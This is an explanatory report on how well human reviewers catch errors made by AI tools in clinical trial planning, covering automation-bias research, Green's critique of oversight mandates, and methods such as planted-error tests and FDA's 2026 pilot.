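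The earlier calculation for the Geneva model, which flags risky protocols, was based on reviewers acting on 40% or 60% of true flags. In Kenya, where very few alerts gave bad advice, the officers acted fully on about 20% of alerts and at least partly on 77%. Most of the Geneva model's flags are false alarms, so reviewers would have more reason to ignore them. But the Kenyan officers had a median of 11 minutes per consultation, while a protocol team can discuss a flag for days.

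### When a reviewer improves on the model

Whether human review helps depends partly on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve accuracy when people were better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination did better than both people alone and AI alone less often than expected.

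Parikh's study fits this pattern, because staff did better than the AI, and the two together did better than either alone. In enrolment forecasting, the AI may do better than people, since investigators are far too optimistic about recruitment. If so, a reviewer who changes the forecast without additional information will probably make it worse.

But this pattern is an average across whole tasks, and a reviewer can be worse than the model at forecasting but better at spotting a particular fault. A sponsor can use both strengths by asking reviewers to look for specific faults instead of producing a second forecast.

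An attentive reviewer can still make mistakes if they misunderstand what the model learned from. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient will live two months. If the patients in the training data received little treatment, a doctor might reasonably try a stronger one, but if they received the strongest treatment, the prediction is a reason to focus on comfort.

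The team simulated a perfectly rational user who updates their beliefs about a treatment after seeing a prediction from a sound model. A single wrong belief, such as one about how the patients in the training data were treated, could make the user's decisions worse than they would be without the model. These were simulations of a simple linear model, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

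A site-selection team could make the same mistake. Suppose a model predicts that a hospital will enrol four patients in a year, and the team's lead is considering paying for a recruitment nurse there. If the hospitals in the training data had no such nurses, adding one could raise enrolment above four. If they all had one, the forecast already includes the nurse's effect. The lead cannot tell which is true from the forecast, but the vendor could explain it in one line of documentation.

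### Which safeguards help?

Judging the case before seeing the model's output makes people more independent, but not always more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Staff might therefore soon look for ways around such a step.

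In the health-care studies that Liu and colleagues combined, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This suggests that a lead who receives a finished list at the end of an automated process is in a weak position. A clinician can still record a first judgement and then compare it with the AI's output.

Explanations of a model's output have not clearly helped reviewers. Jabbour's team showed some clinicians which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on, and these were often irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians' accuracy with the biased model was about 64% with explanations and 62% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no clear overall benefit from explanations. An explanation probably helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad one. "Ranked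 low because of low past enrolment" sounds reasonable for any hospital, but a lead who reads "ranked low because the record contains no enrolment data" knows what to check.

Displaying the model's confidence next to each output made no clear difference in Vaccaro's analysis either. The DELIVER study instead sent uncertain cases to a person, which removed nearly half the errors. A sponsor should probably use uncertainty to decide what people review, rather than expect a displayed percentage to change how they review it. Selecting cases this way works only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, and *TrialDesignBench* warns that language models can be confidently wrong about trial designs.

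The evidence on whether training helps is weak. The doctors in Qazi's experiment made many errors despite 20 hours of training, but they all had the same training, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Practice with feedback did not improve cancer specialists' forecasts of trial results. More specific training might work better, such as showing feasibility staff ten real rankings in which the model had dropped a protocol requirement.

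### How far the results apply to trial planning

The results apply best when the reviewer's task is similar to the one studied, so it helps to group planning errors by what a reviewer can compare them with.

| Planning error | What the reviewer can check | Closest evidence | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads or drops a protocol requirement | The protocol | Patient screening and protocol extraction | Fairly well, if the reviewer opens the protocol |
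| A ranking leaves out a good hospital | The full list of hospitals, if available | The heart failure trial, where staff saw only patients the tool had passed | Well, because nobody can correct an omission they cannot see |
| An enrolment forecast is too high | Past enrolment and local news, but no correct answer yet | Adjustments to sales forecasts | Partly |
| A probability of success is too high | Earlier results for the drug, but no correct answer yet | Experts' forecasts without a model | Weakly |

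Planning teams usually have more time than the people in these experiments. They can call a hospital, ask the vendor a question or wait for a second opinion, which a doctor given a written case cannot do. But companies often buy a model to save time. If a lead who used to spend ten hours on 200 hospitals now has one hour to approve the model's list, the time for each hospital falls from three minutes to 18 seconds. The staff in Parikh's study spent as long on each chart with AI as without it, so the results may not apply to a company that cuts reviewing time.

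Planning decisions also often go to a committee, but most of these experiments tested people working alone. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether committee members correct one another's oversights or each leave it to the others to check the forecast.

Feasibility leads are at a disadvantage because they wait a long time for outcomes that could show a model was wrong. A radiologist can learn within days or weeks that a biopsy contradicted the AI, and may become more careful with similar images.

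Behaviour can also change after the first weeks of use. Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Staff who approve one reasonable-looking ranking after another could instead come to rely on a tool more over time. A sponsor cannot learn which to expect from an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

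### Can a review requirement make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide reliably. He argues that requiring this oversight still reassures people that the algorithm is safe to use. In a passage quoted in *Streamlining Software Reviews*, he warns of "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing their underlying problems.

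He also argues that human oversight can let vendors shift blame to the people using their tools. The manual for COMPAS, which rates defendants' risk of reoffending, states that the algorithm can make mistakes and advises staff to override it where appropriate. If a bad score leads to a bad decision, the vendor can then blame the person who failed to override it. A vendor of a site-ranking model could do the same by stating in its contract that "final decisions rest with qualified staff".

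Before an agency puts an algorithm into use, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. Green does not propose removing people from decisions.

Other researchers accept much of his diagnosis but think that institutions can improve oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and that rules should not depend on trusting any one of them. He recommends safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. For a site ranking, this might mean that the CRO's lead does not review it alone, since the CRO may have promised the sponsor fast enrolment.

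In Parikh's study, staff were more accurate than the tool and improved on its output, so removing their review would have lowered accuracy. Human review can therefore be valuable even when it misses many errors. But Green's objection still applies to the areas where the AI was badly wrong and staff did worse with it than without it. A general statement that "staff check all outputs" would have hidden those areas.

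Requiring evidence in advance could also delay useful tools, especially when outcomes take years, but only tests of forecasts have to wait for enrolment or use past trials. A sponsor can find out within days whether reviewers notice a dropped protocol requirement, because the correct answer is already in the protocol.

Green's concern is probably more serious for planning tools than for models that produce evidence about a drug. Testing the person and the model together, as FDA advises, would provide something close to the evidence Green wants, but FDA's advice mostly does not cover site rankings and enrolment forecasts. A sponsor can therefore name a reviewer as the safeguard for these tools without testing whether the reviewer catches errors.

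## How can a sponsor measure whether its oversight works?

A sponsor can measure its oversight most directly by planting known errors among a model's outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It cannot get this count from ordinary trial records because they cover only the options the sponsor chose. It can use other methods to check related points, such as whether overrides improve on the model, but most need a year or more of outcomes. In April 2026, FDA proposed a pilot on AI in early-phase trials that could produce shared evidence, but the agency does not appear to have named any participants.

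### Why ordinary records are not enough

In the heart trial from earlier sections, a model cuts a list of 200 hospitals to 60, and the feasibility lead opens 40 of them. A year later, the sponsor has enrolment figures for only those 40, so it can't tell whether the model dropped a hospital that would have enrolled 15 patients.

Changes to a protocol hide errors in the same way. Suppose a model flags a visit schedule as too demanding, the sponsor removes two visits, and the trial enrols on time. The sponsor cannot know whether the original schedule would have worked just as well, because no one will run the trial with it.

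Counting overrides doesn't help much either. A lead who replaced five hospitals may have caught all of the model's errors or only five out of 25. Company success rates are just as hard to interpret. Lindus Health, a CRO, reports in *An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline underneath* that 82% of the trials in which it handled enrolment finished on or ahead of the proposed timeline. Good software, careful staff or cautious timelines could explain that figure.

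Five methods can fill some of these gaps.

| Method | What it estimates | Main bias | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Detection rate for the kinds of error planted | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones | Specialist time to write the errors |
| Silent running | How often the model errs, and how often staff disagree with it | Only the sites staff chose have outcomes | Fees for a model nobody uses yet, and a long wait |
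| Back-testing | Detection rate for the model's real errors on past trials | Reviewers or the model may know the results | Staff time to rebuild old planning files |
| Override log | Whether overrides beat the model's recommendations | Rejected options have no outcome | A few minutes per decision, and a long wait |
| Random assignment | Effect of the model and its review on trial results | Teams learn from one another | Many trials over several years |

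### Planting errors in the review queue

A planted-error test could work like this:

1. A specialist who does not review the rankings copies some real outputs and puts one known error in each.
2. A quality manager mixes them into the normal queue and keeps the list of errors.
3. The reviewers work as usual. They know that tests take place, but not when.
4. The manager counts the errors they caught, and removes the rest before anyone acts on them.

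The planted errors should resemble real failures. For example, a specialist could replace a hospital's current staffing data with last year's to imitate the misleading site ranking that Burugupalli and colleagues describe. The specialist could also plant a ranking based on an old protocol or a forecast of 120 patients instead of 12.

Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors. Their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%, so they may be missing anywhere from about 10% to 37% of errors.

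A sponsor needs a larger test to show that detection is very high. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch more than 95% of errors, the reviewers must catch 59 out of 59, because reviewers who catch exactly 95% have just under a 5% chance of doing so. If the sponsor wants to allow one miss, it must plan for 93 errors from the start. Good reviewers will often fail the 59-error test. Even with a true detection rate of 98%, they would catch all 59 only 30% of the time.

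Collecting that many results takes time. If the lead reviews all 200 hospitals and one in 20 contains a planted error, each trial provides ten results, so the sponsor would need six trials to reach 59. It could plant more errors in each trial, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes are likely to look harder than they normally would.

The sponsor also needs separate results for each type of error. Thirty errors might include ten old protocols, ten missing requirements and ten inflated forecasts. Even if reviewers catch all ten old protocols, their true detection rate for that type could be as low as about 74%.

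The test can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers with an 80% detection rate find 12 real errors in the same queue, it probably contained about 15, so about three are left. If the detection rate is anywhere from 63% to 90%, the range given by the interval, the number left could be anywhere from one to seven. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for a subtle fault that the specialist did not think of.

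To test whether leads notice omissions, the specialist can remove a strong hospital from the list of 60 and see if the lead asks about it. If no lead ever asks, the sponsor should show them more of the list.

### Counting false overrides

A reviewer who rejects every output catches every planted error, so the sponsor also needs the false-override rate, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The table shows four invented reviewers who each check 30 planted errors and 170 sound outputs.

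| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 30 | Sound outputs changed, of 170 | Detection rate | False-override rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 30 | 170 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Selective | 24 | 17 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Suspicious | 27 | 68 | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

The difference between the two rates is a simple score, and a reviewer who approves or rejects everything scores zero. However, it weights the two rates equally, and real errors are usually rarer than planted ones. Among 1,000 real outputs with 20 errors, the selective reviewer would catch 16 errors and wrongly change 98 sound outputs, while the suspicious reviewer would catch 18 and wrongly change 392.

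The sponsor has to decide whether catching two more errors is worth 294 more false overrides. It may be worth it if a missed error could injure participants, but probably not if each false override replaces a good hospital with a worse one. Experts also need to check beforehand that the 170 "sound" outputs contain no errors. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a real error in one of them will be marked wrong.

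### Running the model silently

In silent running, the sponsor runs the model on a live trial but hides the output from the planning team. The software stores each recommendation with a time stamp, the team plans as usual, and someone compares the recommendations with the team's plans when results arrive. Lindus Health proposes this for FDA's pilot, with outputs recorded at set intervals and compared with final results across several trials. It stresses that companies must build the comparison in from the start. Lindus sells trial software, so it has an interest in how FDA runs the pilot, but the method would work with any vendor's tool.

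Silent running cannot measure whether reviewers detect errors, because they don't see the model's output, but it does provide a baseline. Suppose the team and the model disagree on 12 of 40 hospitals during silent running. If the lead changes only one hospital per trial once the model is in use, the sponsor should find out why.

The sponsor still won't know how the model's other 12 hospitals would have performed. It could open three of them as extra sites, which would require three more contracts and training visits. Three hospitals are too few to judge a model, but the sponsor could combine the results of several trials.

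### Back-testing with reviewers who do not know the result

For a back-test, staff choose completed trials and rebuild the information planners had at the time. They run the model on that information and give its output to reviewers who do not know how the trials turned out. The sponsor then compares the model's forecasts and the reviewers' revised forecasts with the actual results.

The sponsor must define an error before the test. For example, it could count a site forecast as wrong if it differs from actual enrolment by more than half. Suppose 20 of the model's 60 site forecasts are wrong. If reviewers' changes bring seven of those 20 within the limit and push six of the other 40 outside it, their detection rate is 35% and their false-override rate is 15%. If the same reviewers caught 80% of planted document errors, they are probably much better at checking documents than at correcting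 forecasts.

Back-tests can overstate performance when reviewers remember a trial or a language model was trained on text about it. The sponsor can reduce this by using trials that finished after the model's training data ended, and reviewers who worked on other diseases. But those reviewers may know less about the hospitals, and they can't phone a site to check what its staffing was three years ago. A back-test may therefore understate what local knowledge adds.

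The main cost is rebuilding the files. If each takes half a working day, 40 trials take 20 days before any reviewer has started.

### Scoring the override log

Each entry in an override log should contain the model's output and version, the reviewer's decision, the reason for it and the time. The log must include approvals as well as overrides, because an approved output that later proves wrong is an error the reviewer missed.

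Forecasts are easy to score. If the model predicts 12 patients, the lead changes this to 8 and the hospital enrols 9, the model was wrong by 3 and the lead by 1. Rankings are harder to score because when the lead replaces hospital A with hospital B, only B produces an enrolment figure. The model's forecast for A is a poor substitute for the missing figure, since the lead may have rejected A because of information the model didn't have.

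When both hospitals are acceptable, the sponsor could settle some disagreements by chance. The lead records a preference, and the software randomly picks the lead's choice or the model's. This removes the bias but requires many disagreements. If enrolment typically varies by about four patients between hospitals, the sponsor would need about 125 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two patients between the lead's choices and the model's. The sponsor should exclude any case where the lead has a safety concern.

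### Randomly assigning teams or trials

Random assignment gives the best evidence on whether a model and human review of it improve trials. The sponsor randomly chooses which planning teams, or which trials, get the model's output. The others are planned as usual, while the model runs with its output hidden. The sponsor then compares the two groups on results such as the share of sites that enrol nobody.

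This measures the combined effect of the model and the reviewers. To test the oversight alone, the sponsor can give every team the model and randomise the form of review. For example, half the teams might rate a sample of hospitals before seeing the model's ranking, while the other half see the ranking immediately.

Few sponsors run enough trials to test oversight by comparing outcomes between two groups of trials. Suppose a sponsor hopes to reduce the share of sites that enrol nobody from 25% to 15%. If sites were independent, it would need about 250 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. But sites in the same trial share a protocol and a drug, so their results tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between sites in the same trial and 40 sites per trial, the sponsor would need about 19 trials in each group.

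CROs could reach such numbers more easily. ACRO says its members took part in 7,634 studies in 2025 and argues that they can evaluate a tool across many sponsors and sites at once. But its members sell services that use these tools, so the comparison would need an independent analyst.

### Why a reviewer's first month may not predict the second year

Reviewers change as they get used to a model. They may come to trust it too much, ignore it, or learn when it tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a study could estimate at a given date:

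- **Immediate effect:** how a person's results change when they see the model's advice for the first time.
- **Habituation effect:** how the results of someone who has always had the advice differ from those of someone seeing it for the first time.
- **Global effect:** the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, which compares always having the advice with never having it.
- **Skilling effect:** how someone who loses the advice after long use compares with someone who never had it. A negative effect suggests that they have lost skill.

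A model can be useful in the first month and harmful in the second year if reviewers become habituated to it and the resulting harm outweighs the initial benefit. The reverse can happen if reviewers need time to learn how to use it.

Results can also improve on average while oversight gets worse. The following example applies invented figures to Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of growing automation bias. The AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers agree with it equally often whether it is right or wrong.

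| | Never sees the advice | First use | After long use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Makes the correct decision | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Rejects the AI's advice when it is wrong | 40% | 30% | 10% |

The reviewers make more correct decisions over time because the AI is usually right, but the share of wrong advice they reject falls from 30% to 10%. A sponsor that tracked only correct decisions would conclude that its oversight was improving.

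How a sponsor randomises can also hide the change. If the sponsor shows the advice for a random half of each reviewer's decisions, the reviewer builds up only about half as much trust. In this example, reviewers in the study would reject 20% of wrong advice, twice the rate expected when they see the advice for every decision.

Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering when reviewers gain and lose access to the tool's advice. Some always have it, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. In month 12, the sponsor can compare experienced users with reviewers who are just starting. This separates the effect of long use from other changes during the year, such as harder trials.

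This design needs many decision-makers. In the simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising each decision when trust grew strongly, and about 3,700 when trust grew slowly. The framework also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed and recommends a single decision, which excludes many language-model agents.

A sponsor with a dozen feasibility leads can instead repeat the planted-error test after one, six, 12 and 24 months, using new errors of similar difficulty. With 30 errors per test, the sponsor would detect only a large decline in the share of errors caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, it needs about 80 errors in each of the two tests it compares. It should also give the later tests to leads who have just started using the model, because a decline could also occur if the later errors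 were harder.

### What FDA's pilot asks

FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) asked for advice on a pilot with sponsors of early-phase trials. Possible uses of AI include recruitment, dose selection, safety monitoring and decisions on whether to proceed. The agency published the request on 29 April and later extended the comment period (FDA, 2026).

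Its questions on metrics and success criteria cover seven areas: trial efficiency, decision quality, participant safety and data integrity, AI performance, trustworthiness, comparisons, and qualitative outcomes such as trust and usability. Several apply directly to planning:

- How can FDA evaluate the quality and timeliness of decisions to proceed or stop, including those within companies?
- How can it assess agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions?
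- How should it measure any reduction in late-stage failures that results from better early decisions?
- How should it detect drift?
- Should it compare the trials with past trials, current trials without AI, or simulations?

FDA does not directly ask how often people catch the AI's errors. Agreement between the AI's output and traditional decisions is a poor substitute, because a model that corrected a team's optimistic enrolment estimates would match them less often than a model that repeated them.

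*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals responded to FDA about the agency's AI pilot. The biotechnology trade group BIO said it was unclear whether FDA mainly wanted to promote AI or to receive trial data in real time. BIO warned that poorly defined performance metrics and success criteria could discourage sponsors from taking part. It also asked how FDA would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides by itself.

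PhRMA, which represents drug companies, wanted FDA to apply the same standards to any AI the agency uses in the pilot, including human review before an output influences a regulatory decision. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked what regulatory gap the pilot was meant to close. It also thought the proposed three to six months was short for the information FDA wants.

That criticism is justified for most of the methods above. Six months is enough for a planted-error test, but too short to learn whether reviewers become less careful in their second year or whether a Phase 1 decision prevented a Phase 3 failure. ACRO suggested evaluation rounds of three to six months within an 18-to-36-month programme. It also asked each participant to name one main use of AI and fix its endpoints in advance, which would make it harder to pick a favourable measure afterwards. Because many delays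 in early trials are operational, ACRO wanted FDA to assess non-AI improvements alongside those that use AI.

### Has FDA chosen the participants?

FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and finish choosing participants in August. It does not appear to have announced the criteria or the participants by early December. *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, a trade-press summary by Schell from 3 November, mentions the initiative's request for information but no participants. FDA may have selected companies without naming them.

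Two other FDA projects are easy to confuse with the pilot. The first, announced before the pilot, is a pair of proof-of-concept trials in which AstraZeneca and Amgen send safety signals and endpoints to the agency in real time. FDA has received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, which shows that the data transfer works but does not test how well anyone reviews an AI's output. The second is Operation Trialblazer, formally announced in September, which pairs drugmakers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026).
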